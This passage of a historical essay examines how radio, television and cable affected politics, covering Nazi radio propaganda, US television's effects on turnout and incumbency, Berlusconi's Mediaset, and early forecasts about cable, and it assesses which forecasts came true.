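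Brecht would have agreed with that sentence, and both men noticed the same weakness in the listener's position. Hadamovsky wrote that a newspaper reader who suspected a lie could buy another paper, but a German radio listener had no such check. He thought this was why about a million listeners had joined radio associations. He wanted the state to absorb the associations, and the Nazis had experience taking over such groups. In 1930 they had helped found a federation of radio listeners that demanded the "unlimited politicization" of radio. They then set up some 3,000 listening rooms under their own wardens, and in December 1931 they threw out the federation's board, which their nationalist allies had controlled.

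In March 1933, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, told radio directors that radio was the most important instrument for influencing the masses and would eventually replace the press (Goebbels, 1933, *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry for Public Enlightenment*). The second claim was wrong, since German newspapers were still being published after his regime fell. The Nazis and their coalition partner had just won 52% of the vote, and Goebbels wanted radio to "drum up" the other 48%. In August, at the launch of a cheap radio called the People's Receiver, he promised to double the number of listeners.

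He more or less achieved the doubling. König (2003), in *Mythen um den Volksempfänger* ("Myths about the People's Receiver"), estimates that about 25% of households had a radio in 1933 and 65% in 1941. But König adds that this growth was not unusual by international standards and that the regime never reached its real goal of total coverage. In 1933 fewer than one in ten working-class households had a radio, and listening remained largely a middle-class habit. The People's Receiver lowered the purchase price, but the monthly fee still deterred poorer households, and Goebbels kept the fee at that level because it funded much of his ministry.

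König also points out that, contrary to a popular story, the People's Receiver could pick up foreign stations, and the Nazis boasted about it. Listeners could therefore switch to them, at some legal risk. That helps to explain why the regime moved towards entertainment after a year in which German radio carried fifty of Hitler's speeches. Music filled about two thirds of the schedule between 1933 and 1939.

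### Who had the microphone

The republic's defenders were the first to use radio for politics. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties forced a referendum against paying war reparations. The government campaigned against them on the air, and from then on radio carried more and more pro-government news and speeches. The table shows who got airtime in each parliamentary campaign, based on Adena and colleagues' count of appearances.

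| Election | On the air during the campaign | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | No party | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | Major parties except the Nazis and Communists | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | Government 16 times, Nazis 3 times | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | Government 17 times, Nazis never | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | Nazis 28 times, their coalition partner 12 times, other parties never | 43.9% |

In the second half of 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen's government nationalised the regional broadcasting companies, appointed commissioners to monitor their broadcasts, and reserved time every day for its own messages. On 30 January 1933 President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor. No German station had put Hitler on the air before then, but he spoke on the radio sixteen times in the five weeks before the election.

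### One set of transmitters, two opposite effects

Adena and colleagues used this switch to estimate what radio did to the Nazi vote. They calculated from each transmitter's position, frequency and power how strong its signal would have been in more than 900 districts. Engineers had not built the transmitters to help or hurt any party, so comparing districts with good and bad reception comes close to a natural experiment.

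It is not quite as clean as the study of Father Coughlin's American broadcasts, which relied on hills that happened to block the signal. Much of Germany is too flat for that, so here most of the variation comes from distance to a transmitter, and engineers put transmitters near big cities, where people voted differently anyway. To deal with this, the authors allowed for population, distance to the nearest city, region, occupation, religion and how each district had voted in 1924. They also followed the same districts over time, using an equation that in simplified form is:

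Nazi vote = β × (slant × exposure) + district effect + election effect + controls

Exposure measures how well a district could receive radio. Slant is 0 in 1928, when radio was neutral, −1 from 1929 to 1932, when it favoured the government, and +1 in 1933. The district effect controls for everything about a district that did not change, and the election effect controls for national swings such as the one that followed the economic crash. The estimate of β was positive, as it should be if control of content mattered.

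Better radio reception went with slower growth in the Nazi vote in 1930 and faster growth in 1933, and two checks make this pattern more convincing. In 1928, before radio carried political news, signal strength had no significant relation to the vote for the Nazis or any other party. The pattern also held when each district's signal was fixed at its level on a single date, so the expansion of the network cannot explain the change between the two years.

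They then estimated how the Nazis would have done with no radio at all. In 1930 each percentage point of households predicted to subscribe to radio lowered the Nazi share by 0.217 points. The average district had a predicted rate of 18.76%, so radio cost the Nazis about 4.1 points. Without it they would have won 22.3% instead of 18.2%, close behind the Social Democrats' 24.5%. In March 1933 each percentage point raised the Nazi share by 0.128 points, and the average predicted rate was 22.83%. Without radio the Nazis would have won 41.0% instead of 43.9%, a difference of 2.9 points. Both estimates extrapolate from differences between districts to the whole country, and they miss any effect that radio had everywhere at once. They are therefore good evidence of the direction of radio's effect but rougher evidence of its size.

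"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that the government's broadcasts of 1930 persuaded about 37% of the listeners they could have persuaded, and the Nazi broadcasts of 1933 only about 10%. The gap doesn't show that the government's broadcasts were better. The figures assume four voters per subscription, and it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. The Nazis also had only five weeks, and they aimed their campaign at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

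### Denunciations, and towns where propaganda backfired

Elections no longer measured opinion after 1933, so Adena and colleagues looked at what ordinary Germans did by choice. They counted antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper Der Stürmer between 1935 and 1938. They also counted the Jews deported from each city before mass deportation became systematic in 1942, because most Gestapo cases against Jews until then began with a denunciation by a local person.

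Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, deportations were 21% higher and letters 22% higher. Signal strength had no significant average effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938, probably because the party organised them itself.

The effect of radio differed between towns. Among cities that had a Jewish community in the fourteenth century, the effect was roughly three times the national average in those where a pogrom took place during the Black Death. In those without a pogrom, a stronger signal went with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. The study suggests that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to trust the regime less, and that some may have hidden Jewish neighbours. If the broadcasts had merely led people to believe that nobody would punish antisemitic acts, they might have had no effect in these towns, but they should not have reduced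 deportations and letters.

Whether a town had a pogrom six centuries earlier is an odd measure of what its people believed in 1935. Two other measures, the far-right vote in 1924 and inequality in landholding, also show that radio worked better on receptive audiences. But the evidence for the reversal comes almost entirely from the medieval pogroms, so it deserves less confidence than the other findings.

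### Goebbels as a witness

Goebbels said in the August speech, which the German Propaganda Archive publishes as *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power* (1933), that "it would not have been possible for us to take power" without the radio and the aeroplane. He was not a neutral judge, since radio fees funded his ministry and he was opening a trade exhibition of radio sets. The historian Zimmermann, quoted by Adena and colleagues, argued that such boasts had misled later historians into thinking the propaganda worked.

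Goebbels was wrong to credit radio with the Nazis' rise to power. Nazi politicians had appeared on it only four times before Hitler became chancellor, and the party's vote grew fourteenfold between 1928 and July 1932 with radio mostly against it. His claim about the aeroplane, which carried Hitler from rally to rally in 1932, is not much more accurate. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) studied how Hitler's public speeches affected the vote, and the University of Konstanz summarises the finding as a "negligible impact". The exception was the presidential run-off of 1932, when rallies added one or two points in the places he visited, according to IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't The Deciding Factor In Nazi Party Rise*. Other forms of campaigning may have had more effect. *Going Viral* (2025), a study of Nazi marches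 through Hamburg, reports that the marches raised the party's average support, although some areas turned against it.

The evidence better supports Goebbels's claims about radio's use after the party took office. Even then, the estimated 2.9 points from radio were only about a quarter of what the Nazis gained between November 1932 and March 1933, and during their weeks in office before the March vote they were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. Hadamovsky, who had as much reason as Goebbels to praise radio, credited the victory to "living propaganda and organization" and thought that speeches read from a desk could not lead the masses.

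### What a forecaster could have known in 1932

Germany's radio transmitters, sets and audience were nearly the same in January 1933 as in February. Anyone forecasting from radio's technical features, such as its reach into every home or the listener's inability to reply, would have predicted the same winner in both months and been wrong in one of them. Those features did support a conditional forecast that whoever controlled the programmes would gain. Predicting which party would gain also required knowing who would control the programmes, and that depended on law and politics.

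Papen's reforms were public law, so anyone could see that the next chancellor would take over a centralised radio system on his first day in office. Whether that chancellor would be Hitler depended on negotiations among a few politicians, which knowledge of radio did not help predict. Bredow, whom the Nazis imprisoned, had wrongly assumed that democrats would keep running the state.

Radio technology did not make government control likely everywhere. Tworek compares American, German and British radio policy in *The Savior of the Nation?* and finds surprisingly similar institutions and ambitions in the 1920s, before politics and culture led the three countries to diverge. By the late 1930s two private networks dominated American radio, while in Germany the government decided what went on the air. Even a correct forecast of who would control radio would not have shown how much they would gain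 from it, because that varied from town to town with what listeners already believed.

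## Television, from the 1930s to the 1970s

Television's forecasters had a precedent that radio's had lacked. The companies that dominated American radio also developed television, and the FCC licensed both. Commercial television began in the United States on 1 July 1941. The Second World War halted its growth almost at once, but it spread very fast afterwards. By 1960, 87% of households had a set and watched for an average of five and a half hours a day.

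### Forecasts from 1930 to 1962

Much of the press was cool towards television in the mid-1930s. Journalists remembered the promises made for radio and predicted that television would also fill up with advertising and light entertainment, according to Willihnganz's *Debating Mass Communication During the Rise and Fall of Broadcasting* (1994). In *Television: A Struggle for Power*, Frank Waldrop and Joseph Borkin argued that monopoly was the greatest problem facing the FCC. Robert Robins, who spoke for the film studios, wanted the FCC to ban advertising and let viewers pay instead. He had an obvious motive, since advertising money would help the networks compete with Hollywood.

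Bernard Smith, who wrote for Harper's magazine in the 1940s, gave the most detailed warning. Smith doubted that television would inform the public better than radio had if it operated under the same rules, and made two forecasts that we can check. The first was that stations would open in prosperous cities and neglect places like the rural South, because advertisers wanted to reach people with money to spend. The second was that few people would be able to make programmes, because the FCC licensed only those who could afford a studio and a transmitter. Smith compared this to allowing only owners of printing plants to publish books.

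Smith proposed splitting the licence in two. Some companies would run stations that carried other people's programmes, much as a telephone company carries calls, and others would hold permits to make programmes. Nobody could hold both, and the two groups would share the revenue. Neither the FCC nor Congress seriously considered the idea.

The industry's forecasts were about voters. In 1937 William Paley, the president of the CBS network, said that anyone who attacked commercial broadcasting was attacking democracy. Later CBS executives were more specific. In 1960 Sig Mickelson, who headed the network's news division, expected television to give all Americans "a clearer understanding of trends and issues". In 1962 Frank Stanton, then president of CBS, spoke of a "new direct and sensitive link between Washington and the people". *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) quotes Mickelson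 and Stanton.

In November 1959, John F. Kennedy, then a senator preparing to run for president, wrote in TV Guide that television had drastically changed campaigns, conventions, candidates and costs (quoted in Today I Found Out's *This Day in History*, 2014). He thought a "slick or bombastic orator" would do worse on television than a more congenial candidate. He told voters to watch campaign money and how candidates presented themselves, and said they had the power "to perceive deception, to shut off gimmickry, to reward honesty" (National Constitution Center, *JFK's warnings about television, money and politics ring true today*).

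Edward R. Murrow, CBS's best-known reporter, gave a more pessimistic forecast in a 1958 speech to fellow broadcasters, which the Columbia Journalism Review reprints. He complained that television between 8 and 11 p.m. made only "fleeting and spasmodic reference" to the dangers facing the country, and he expected the country to suffer if this continued.

Edward R. Murrow blamed television's shortcomings on how it made money. Executives from advertising and show business had the final say over news, sponsors wanted the largest possible audience, and many local stations declined to carry programmes without a sponsor. He recalled that CBS and NBC had delayed a presidential address on the risk of war with the Soviet Union and China by 75 minutes. But he believed that television could teach if people were determined to use it that way, and that otherwise it was "merely wires and lights in a box"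 (quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Edward R. Murrow at 100*, 2008).

### Why there were three networks

A city could have only so many stations, which limited how many companies could compete for its viewers. Stations on the same channel interfere with each other unless they are far apart, and the FCC had issued more than a hundred licences between 1946 and 1948 without spacing the stations widely enough. In September 1948 it stopped licensing new stations while it revised the channel assignments, and it resumed in April 1952.

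The new plan relied heavily on channels in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band, which few viewers could receive. According to *The Incumbent in the Living Room* (Prior 2006), no set made before 1952 could pick up UHF, and most sets made over the next decade could not either. In 1960 only 8% of households had a set that could receive it. To reach a large audience, a station needed one of the older very-high-frequency (VHF) channels.

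Nicholas Johnson (1968), then an FCC commissioner, wrote in *The Media Barons and the Public Interest*, a warning about media owners, that most of the fifty largest markets had three commercial VHF stations. Those markets held about 75% of the country's television homes. A network needs a station in nearly every large market to sell a national audience to advertisers, so there was room for about three networks. NBC and CBS already had strong ties to station owners from radio. ABC, the former NBC radio chain, became the third network. A fourth, DuMont, could not find enough stations and closed in the mid-1950s.

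Stations stayed with the networks because programmes were expensive. If a drama cost $100,000 to make, a single station would have had to pay the full amount, but ABC's 137 primary affiliates of 1966 could have split it equally for about $730 each. Those affiliates could reach 93% of the country's television homes.

In the 1970s, roughly nine in ten households watching television in the evening were watching one of the three networks. If each network had 30% of the audience, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be at least 2,700. As with radio, measuring concentration by station ownership understates it. Each network owned five VHF stations, about 3% of the roughly 150 in the fifty largest markets, so the three networks' holdings together add only about 33 to the index.

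### Turnout and knowledge

Angus Campbell, who helped found modern election surveys at the University of Michigan, asked in the title of a 1962 article whether television had reshaped politics. He concluded that it largely had not, because he saw little sign that it had raised turnout or made the public better informed. This fitted the research of the time. Columbia University studies in the 1940s and 1950s had found that the media mostly reinforced what voters already thought, according to *Mass Communications and the 1976 Presidential Election*, an article from the Social Science Research Council. Campbell was right that the executives' promises had not come true, but he wrote too early to see the full decline in turnout, which was steepest between 1960 and 1974.

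Gentzkow estimated how much of that fall television caused. Heavy and light viewers differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to show this, so he compared about 3,000 counties by the year they got their first station. The war and the licence freeze had spread out those years in ways that had little to do with local politics.

But large, rich cities still tended to get television first, and they might have voted differently anyway. Gentzkow dealt with this by using the fact that a station's signal reached roughly 100 miles. Newton County, Indiana, had 27 people per square mile and no urban population, but it got television early because it was near Chicago. Comparing such counties with similar ones far from any big city comes fairly close to a natural experiment. In simplified form, the equation is:

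Turnout = γ × (years since the first station) + county effect + region-and-year effect + controls

Each year of television lowered turnout by an estimated 0.136 percentage points. The effect was larger in midterm elections, at about two points per decade of television. In presidential years it was about 0.7 points per decade, which is not statistically different from zero. The effect also appeared in the least densely populated third of counties alone, so changes that began in the cities are unlikely to explain it.

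Television's total effect on turnout is less certain. The table shows Gentzkow's estimates of the reduction outside the South by 1970, in percentage points, under three assumptions.

| Assumption about the effect | Off-year elections | Presidential elections |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every county, constant over time | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Differs between counties, constant over time | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Differs between counties and can weaken over time | 5.6 | 3.1 |

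Gentzkow prefers the third. Outside the South, average turnout fell by 11 points in off-year elections and 13 in presidential ones between the 1950s and the 1980s and 1990s, so television would explain about half of the off-year decline and about a quarter of the presidential one. He advises great caution about these totals.

His explanation is that television gave people more entertainment and less political information. In the 1950s the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and network radio carried about seven times as much regular news as network television. In a 1952 survey, people in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely than similar people elsewhere to have read about the campaign in a newspaper, and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among those who planned to vote, they were also 25 points less likely to be able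 to name a candidate for the House of Representatives. The size of that last gap is doubtful, since only 26% of the whole group could name one and the estimate comes from 653 answers to a single survey. But turnout also fell most in local races, which television covered least.

Strömberg's work on the 1920s and 1930s found that radio raised voter turnout, but a forecaster who expected the same from television on that basis would have been wrong. Gentzkow suggests that people could read a newspaper while listening to the radio but found it harder to do so while watching television. Newspaper circulation per head had not fallen when radio arrived, but it began to fall when television did.

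Prior's finding on knowledge seems to contradict Gentzkow's. In surveys from 1958 to 1970, people with little schooling knew more about Congress and about their own representative if their district had more television stations. The share of them who knew which party controlled the House both before and after the election was 36% with no local station and 42% with five. Prior reports that many local newscasts in the 1960s spent most of their time on politics and government, which a viewer in 1952 would not have seen. People who found newspapers hard to read also had less to lose by switching to television. Mickelson and Stanton were wrong about the electorate as a whole, but they may have been right about its least educated members.

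### Incumbents and money

In June 1955 Russell Baker wrote in the New York Times that television had put "the key to every voter's living room" in the congressman's hand. This was more specific than anything the executives said about voters. Congress ran its own recording studio, where a member could make a one-minute film for $4.40 and send it home by air for a few dollars more. Local stations gladly used the films because they cost almost nothing and the FCC expected stations to broadcast public affairs. By 1959, 160 representatives used the studio at least every other week, and by 1973 it had 353 regular users.

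Prior tested whether this won votes. Among voters with little schooling, the estimated chance of voting for the incumbent was 56% in a district with no local station and 64% in one with three. Voters with an average education showed no such effect. From election returns, Prior estimated that television added half a point or less to incumbents' vote share in most elections of the 1950s, but 2.8 points in 1968. The total incumbency advantage had grown from two or three points in the early 1950s to about eight, and Prior attributes a quarter to a third of the late-1960s advantage to television.

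Prior's evidence is weaker than Gentzkow's because it compares different districts at the same time, and districts with many stations may have differed in ways that Prior's controls for size, region and challenger quality did not capture. Prior could not follow the same districts over time because too few kept the same boundaries and had an incumbent running against an opponent both before and after their first station arrived.

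Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder (2006), in *Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections*, used the borders of television markets to test whether coverage helps incumbents. Much of New Jersey, for example, gets its television from New York or Philadelphia, whose stations have less reason to cover New Jersey's governor. If coverage does help, governors and senators should do worse in counties that receive out-of-state television. They did not do measurably worse, as the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

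Prior objected that nobody could confirm that out-of-state stations had given these incumbents less coverage in the 1950s and 1960s, and that incumbents might have been better able to afford advertising there. The political scientist Daniel Moskowitz has since compared the same two kinds of market and reported, in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that viewers of in-state television know more about their governor and senators. This makes it more likely that Ansolabehere and colleagues were comparing places with different coverage, although it does not show what happened in the 1960s.

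Both results may be correct, since they concern different offices. Voters probably already knew their senators and governors, while a House member had more to gain from a weekly film on the local news. Baker was writing about Congress, and his forecast was probably right for House members, but the best available test counts against it for higher offices.

Kennedy's warning about money is harder to check. Johnson estimated that radio and television made up roughly 60% of all campaign spending in 1968, so costs did matter. Incumbents, according to Prior, usually had more money than their challengers and could buy more airtime. But this evidence does not show how many elections money decided, or whether rich candidates gained more from television than from earlier kinds of campaigning.

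### Candidates and parties

If Kennedy was right, television would help a candidate with the right manner win without the party's support. In an early example, at the 1952 Republican convention, Robert Taft's supporters wanted to keep cameras out of a hearing on disputed delegates, while Dwight Eisenhower's staff wanted them in, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Politics Transformed*. Eisenhower's side won that argument and later the nomination. Kennedy was elected president a year after his article. The National Constitution Center gives television much of the credit, but he won the popular vote by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so almost anything could have decided the election.

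Over the next three decades the parties did lose influence. *Television, Mass Polling and the Mass Media* (1997) describes how they gave up much of their role as go-betweens between politicians and voters while television became the public's main source of news. But after 1968 both parties also let primary elections choose most of their convention delegates, which would have weakened party leaders even without television.

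Moskowitz's comparison comes closer to isolating television's effect. He found that people who receive news about their own state's politicians are two to three percentage points more likely to split their ticket, voting for one party for president and another for governor or senator. That supports Kennedy's forecast, but the effect is modest and depends on local news, while Kennedy was mainly describing national campaigns. The voters are also of a later generation.

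His hope that viewers would reward honesty is too vague to check, but they had less information to judge by than he might have wished. According to the SSRC article, policy and leadership made up 50% of election news in 1940, and the comparable figure for 1976 was about 30%.

### What happened to the warnings about owners

Smith was right about where television would start. Counties that had a station before 1945 were 60% urban on average, compared with 26% for those that got one in 1952 or later, and they were also much richer. But television spread to rural areas too. By 1960 only 0.7% of the population lived in markets without their own station, and many of them could pick up a neighbouring market's signal. Smith had underestimated how quickly owners would want to reach poorer audiences. He also forecast that few people would control what went on the air, which was true for as long as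 three networks dominated the evening. The journalists who expected advertising and light entertainment were right too.

Johnson also drew on the history of radio, quoting Congressman Luther Johnson's warning of 1926. He believed that many politicians now treated a handful of media owners as their real constituency. His main example was the plan to sell ABC to International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), a conglomerate with telephone and defence business around the world. During the FCC's hearings on the merger, an ITT vice president visited a New York Times reporter and asked whether she felt responsible to shareholders who might lose money because of her articles. Johnson thought the greater danger was that journalists would learn not to propose stories that might offend an owner.

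He was right about concentration but too pessimistic in fearing that no other institution could restrain the owners. ITT had already dropped the merger while the Justice Department was challenging it in court. By 1975 the FCC had limited how much of the evening the networks could fill and barred new joint ownership of a newspaper and a television station in the same city. Stations and politicians also had influence over each other, since House members got free airtime from stations that needed to satisfy the FCC.

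The clearest measured case of an owner turning television into political power comes from Italy. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, spread gradually across the country in the early 1980s and at first showed only entertainment. Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994 and became prime minister. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people who had received Mediaset early were more likely to vote for his party, and that the effect lasted for five elections. An earlier draft, *Voting Alone* (2013), estimated the difference at between one and two percentage points for towns that received the channels before 1985. Like the study of Father Coughlin's broadcasts, the draft used differences in reception caused by terrain.

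Heavy viewers, who were mostly very young or elderly, accounted for the effect. People who had watched the channels as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and Durante and colleagues think this made them more open to Berlusconi's populism. Like the German radio estimates, the comparison leaves out anything that reached the whole country at once, such as Berlusconi's use of his channels during the 1994 campaign. His total gain from owning them could therefore have been larger.

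Johnson had expected owners to gain influence through the news, but Mediaset's early schedules carried no news. Murrow came closer, because he thought watching mostly entertainment would harm the public's judgement, but he did not foresee that an owner would benefit.

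## Cable television and two-way services, 1968 to the 2000s

Three networks dominated American television because most big cities had room for only about three strong stations. Cable seemed to remove that limit. A cable company used a tall antenna to pick up stations that a household's own aerial could not, then sent their programmes by wire to subscribers for a monthly fee. Small businesses started the first systems around 1950 in places with poor reception, and the industry called itself community antenna television, or CATV.

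Cable could also carry more channels than most viewers could receive over the air. Streeter's history of the hopes people placed in cable, *Blue Skies and Strange Bedfellows* (1997), reports that capacity grew from three channels to eight in the 1950s, to twelve by the mid-1960s and to twenty or more soon afterwards. Nicholas Johnson, the FCC commissioner who had warned about media owners, said that comparing the cable to a telephone wire was like "comparing Niagara Falls to a garden hose".

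Engineers could reserve part of a cable's capacity for signals sent back from the home. Veith's book *Talk-Back TV* (1976) explains how hundreds of homes could share one channel. A central computer sends out messages as electrical pulses, and each terminal accepts only the messages that begin with its own address. The research organisation Mitre designed such a system for business data, with 17-bit addresses, enough for 2^17 = 131,072 terminals. The simplest terminal would report a meter reading or the channel in use. One with a keypad would let a viewer order goods, answer a poll or vote, and a camera and microphone would let the viewer send back television pictures.

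Very few homes had anything like this around 1970. Local broadcasters, who saw cable as a threat to their profits, had persuaded the FCC to keep it out of the hundred largest markets. The forecasts that follow mostly described a system nobody had yet built.

### Why people expected citizens to gain

In May 1970 Ralph Lee Smith published "The Wired Nation" in The Nation, which had published concerns about radio's owners in 1922. He foresaw a "communications center" in every home and office that would deliver newspapers, mail, shopping, banking and library data. He wanted the government to commit to building an "electronic highway system". A book followed in 1972.

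Smith's hopes were conditional. He warned that a few companies might control cable, that each town might have a monopoly operator, and that cable might repeat the networks' style of programming. To prevent these outcomes, he wanted local groups to organise, and regulators to limit prices and stop operators from controlling what they carried.

Other optimists named the groups they expected to gain. In 1968 a presidential task force under Eugene Rostow suggested that minorities would feel less alienated if cable let them address the country, and that this might reduce the unrest in black ghettos. Don Le Duc, a professor who studied cable regulation, imagined a communications process "controlled by each individual subscriber", in which the operator did little more than carry messages.

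The sociologist Amitai Etzioni saw two-way cable as a shortcut to participatory democracy, an electronic version of the town meeting. He also wrote that if people's expectations were unrealistic, the system "might help them adjust their aspirations", a use that had less to do with citizens' power.

Research institutions made these ideas more credible. The RAND Corporation, a think tank, began to study cable in 1969 with money from the Ford Foundation. The first report in the series, Leland Johnson's *The Future of Cable Television* (1970), argued that the FCC should let cable grow freely and carry distant stations, as long as it paid for their programmes. Johnson expected "a far richer TV menu", a forecast about viewers' choice rather than their political influence. The report of the Sloan Commission on Cable Communications, which the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation set up in June 1970, went further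 into politics, with chapters on politics and "the community voice" as well as ownership and entertainment. By Veith's count, private foundations put at least $6.2 million into cable research.

### How different interests came to sound like one opinion

In 1969 Irving Kahn, the president of the country's largest cable company, told Congress that a "great and growing body of competent, impartial opinion" saw the potential of cable. His claim was convincing at the time because scientists, economists, liberal campaigners and journalists were saying similar things. Kahn later went to prison for bribing city officials to get a franchise.

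Streeter shows that cable's early advocates wanted different things. Activists wanted ordinary people to make programmes, while cable operators wanted the FCC to lift its restrictions. A group of economists thought television was dull because there were too few channels, and expected competition to improve it. Liberal reformers wanted an alternative to commercial television, and Rostow's circle wanted one federal agency to coordinate telecommunications.

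Early forecasts about cable could seem to agree because the grand predictions usually came in the opening or closing paragraphs of much narrower reports. A New York City task force devoted most of its fifty-page report to local details, such as how the city should regulate rates, and ended with a passage about cable's "glittering" promise. Other writers repeated the promise and mostly ignored the recommendations.

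The change of name from "community antenna television" (CATV) to "cable" also made it easier to discuss the system's effects without asking who would run it. The old name described a service that somebody provided, whereas "cable" sounded like a new technology with effects of its own. In 1969 a guide to American magazines listed six articles with "CATV" in the title and two with "cable". In 1971 it listed five with "CATV" and ten with "cable".

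Each group then took the others' enthusiasm as support for its own hopes. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, backed cable because it wanted Congress to create a national network open to everyone on equal terms. Congress never gave that plan much attention, but the group's support still strengthened the case for loosening restrictions on the cable industry. In 1972 the FCC opened the large markets to cable.

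Streeter concludes that the activists helped release the commercial forces they hoped to resist. He cannot prove that the FCC would have kept its restrictions without them, since the operators were also lobbying hard. But the operators had campaigned for years with little success before they gained outside support. The number of experts who agreed in 1970 is weak evidence for their forecasts, because they were repeating one another.

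### Feldberg's dissent

Not everybody was so hopeful. A writer in Radical Software, a magazine for video activists, thought cable probably had as many possible bad consequences as good ones. The most detailed dissent was Ross Feldberg's *Cable TV*, published in January 1974 in Science for the People, the magazine of a group of left-wing scientists. Feldberg (1974) began with how larger companies bought into the industry while the FCC held back cable's expansion between 1966 and 1968. By 1969, he wrote, broadcasters, telephone companies and newspapers held 75% of cable system ownership.

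His other forecasts followed from this. Laying cable cost so much that investors would demand exclusive franchises, which would create a monopoly in each area. The owners would want a large market for communications and merchandise and had no interest in participatory democracy, so the electronic town hall would amount to little. They would resist public access channels and would be unlikely to wire poor inner-city districts.

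He also wrote that people who used two-way cable to bank, shop or consult a doctor might leave computer files of everything they did. He thought the government could study the viewing habits of 1,000 known community organisers, search tens of thousands of other homes for similar habits, and so identify "troublemakers" before they had made any trouble. It could also send slightly different messages to different ethnic groups and classes, poll their television sets to see which worked best, and use that one for the whole country.

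Feldberg did not trust the law to protect people against any of this. He reported that at a scientific meeting in 1972 a woman told Etzioni she already had a two-way cable system at home, the telephone, and suspected it was tapped. Etzioni answered that if she was worried about spying, she could unplug her cable television.

The 75% figure may be too high. In *Cable TV and the Public Interest*, Jerrold Oppenheim, a civil liberties lawyer who edited a newsletter about cable, reported that broadcasters' share of cable systems rose from 30% in March 1971 to 38% a year later. Telephone companies and newspapers would have needed a similar share to bring the total to 75%. Still, both writers saw established media companies moving into cable.

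| What Feldberg expected of cable | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The electronic town hall would amount to little | Fewer than 1% of homes had two-way cable in 1983 | Right |
| Cable would create a vast market | 33 million homes had cable in 1983 | Right about the size, but people paid for entertainment |
| Each area would have a monopoly operator | Federal law protected local monopolies from 1984 | Right |
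| Companies would resist public access channels | They did, and the channels stayed short of money | Right |
| Companies would neglect poor inner-city districts | Cable reached the cities later than the countryside, but it did reach them | Doubtful |
| Computers would hold files on people's banking, shopping and medical interviews | Hardly anyone used cable for these things | Wrong |
| The government would use cable to find activists and tailor its messages | No such system came into use | Wrong |

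### Who controlled the channels

In 1972 the FCC required new cable systems in the hundred largest markets to have at least twenty channels and reserve one each for the public, local government and education. Oppenheim reported that Teleprompter, Kahn's old company, refused to comply in Joliet, Illinois, and that an operator in Stark County, Ohio, asked to provide one set of access channels for five communities. The FCC agreed to the Ohio request because the communities had only 2,000 people in total. Another operator then cited that decision when it asked for the same treatment in four Michigan communities with 12,000 people.

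The access channels survived into the 1990s, though with poor equipment and little money. They gave some residents a way onto television that no network had offered, so the activists' hopes had some basis. But the channels gave residents only a chance to speak, and their programmes had to compete for attention with every other channel on the cable.

The optimists' more important proposal was to run cable like the telephone, with the operator carrying anyone's message and having no say over its content. Bernard Smith had made a similar proposal for television in the 1940s. Ralph Lee Smith, Oppenheim and a White House committee all supported it for cable, although the committee's version would not have taken effect until half the country had cable. In 1976 Veith still thought such a rule would probably come eventually, at least for some channels.

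Ralph Lee Smith's hopes for cable depended on rules that never came. Congress did nearly the opposite in 1984, when it gave operators a legal monopoly in their own areas and stopped cities from regulating their content or subscription fees. The failure of Smith's hopes therefore doesn't count heavily against his judgement. His warnings about monopoly and concentration came true.

By the early 1990s the six largest cable operators served almost half of all subscribers. If the six were equal in size, they would add only about 400 to a national Herfindahl–Hirschman index, far less than the 2,700 or more for the three networks' evening audience in the 1970s. But a household could not choose an operator from another town, and where only one operator served a town, the index for the local cable market was 10,000.

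Operators also bought into the companies that made programmes. Ted Turner, the founder of the news channel CNN, needed money in the mid-1980s after buying a film library, and sold a large part of his company to fourteen of the biggest cable operators. In 1993 six of the fifteen directors on its board represented Time Warner and Tele-Communications Inc., two part-owners that were among the six largest operators. Cable had produced an important new broadcaster, but within a few years cable operators had a large say in running it.

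### Why two-way cable failed

The National Science Foundation paid for trials of two-way cable in the mid-1970s. In one, in Reading, Pennsylvania, elderly residents used a system that relied more on what people in the town could offer each other than on outside experts. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, reports that the service was still running long after the grant ended. This is the best evidence that some version of the optimists' idea could work, but the service did not spread, and Elton suggests that the place or the effort put into the trial may have been unusual.

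The main commercial attempt at two-way services was QUBE, which the cable company Warner-Amex abandoned in 1984. Operators elsewhere had promised cities such services to win franchises, but dropped the promises when they renegotiated.

The costs had already given reason to doubt two-way cable. Veith reported Mitre's estimate that a new two-way system in a city the size of Washington would need 70% of the city as customers for four years to break even. That would have made two-way cable almost as common as the telephone, and nobody had shown that so many people wanted it.

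Feldberg judged the owners' interests well, but the dangers he described required the same terminals as the town hall he dismissed. He seems to have assumed that shopping and banking would pay for them. Pool's finding about the telephone also applies to Feldberg, who understood what the equipment could do and who would own it but did not ask whether customers would pay for it. The risk was real, because a two-way operator could easily tell which channel a set was tuned to, as Oppenheim pointed out. But cable companies never had enough two-way customers to make such records very useful to a government.

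### Posner and the unused frequencies

Economists who favoured cable argued that television offered little variety because there were too few channels. In 1972 Richard Posner, a legal economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that nearly two thirds of the UHF channels the government had set aside for television were unused. He argued that broadcasting cost about as much as sending programmes by cable, so if people with good programmes had only been waiting for an available channel, they should already have taken the unused ones. He concluded that there was too little demand to support many more programmes.

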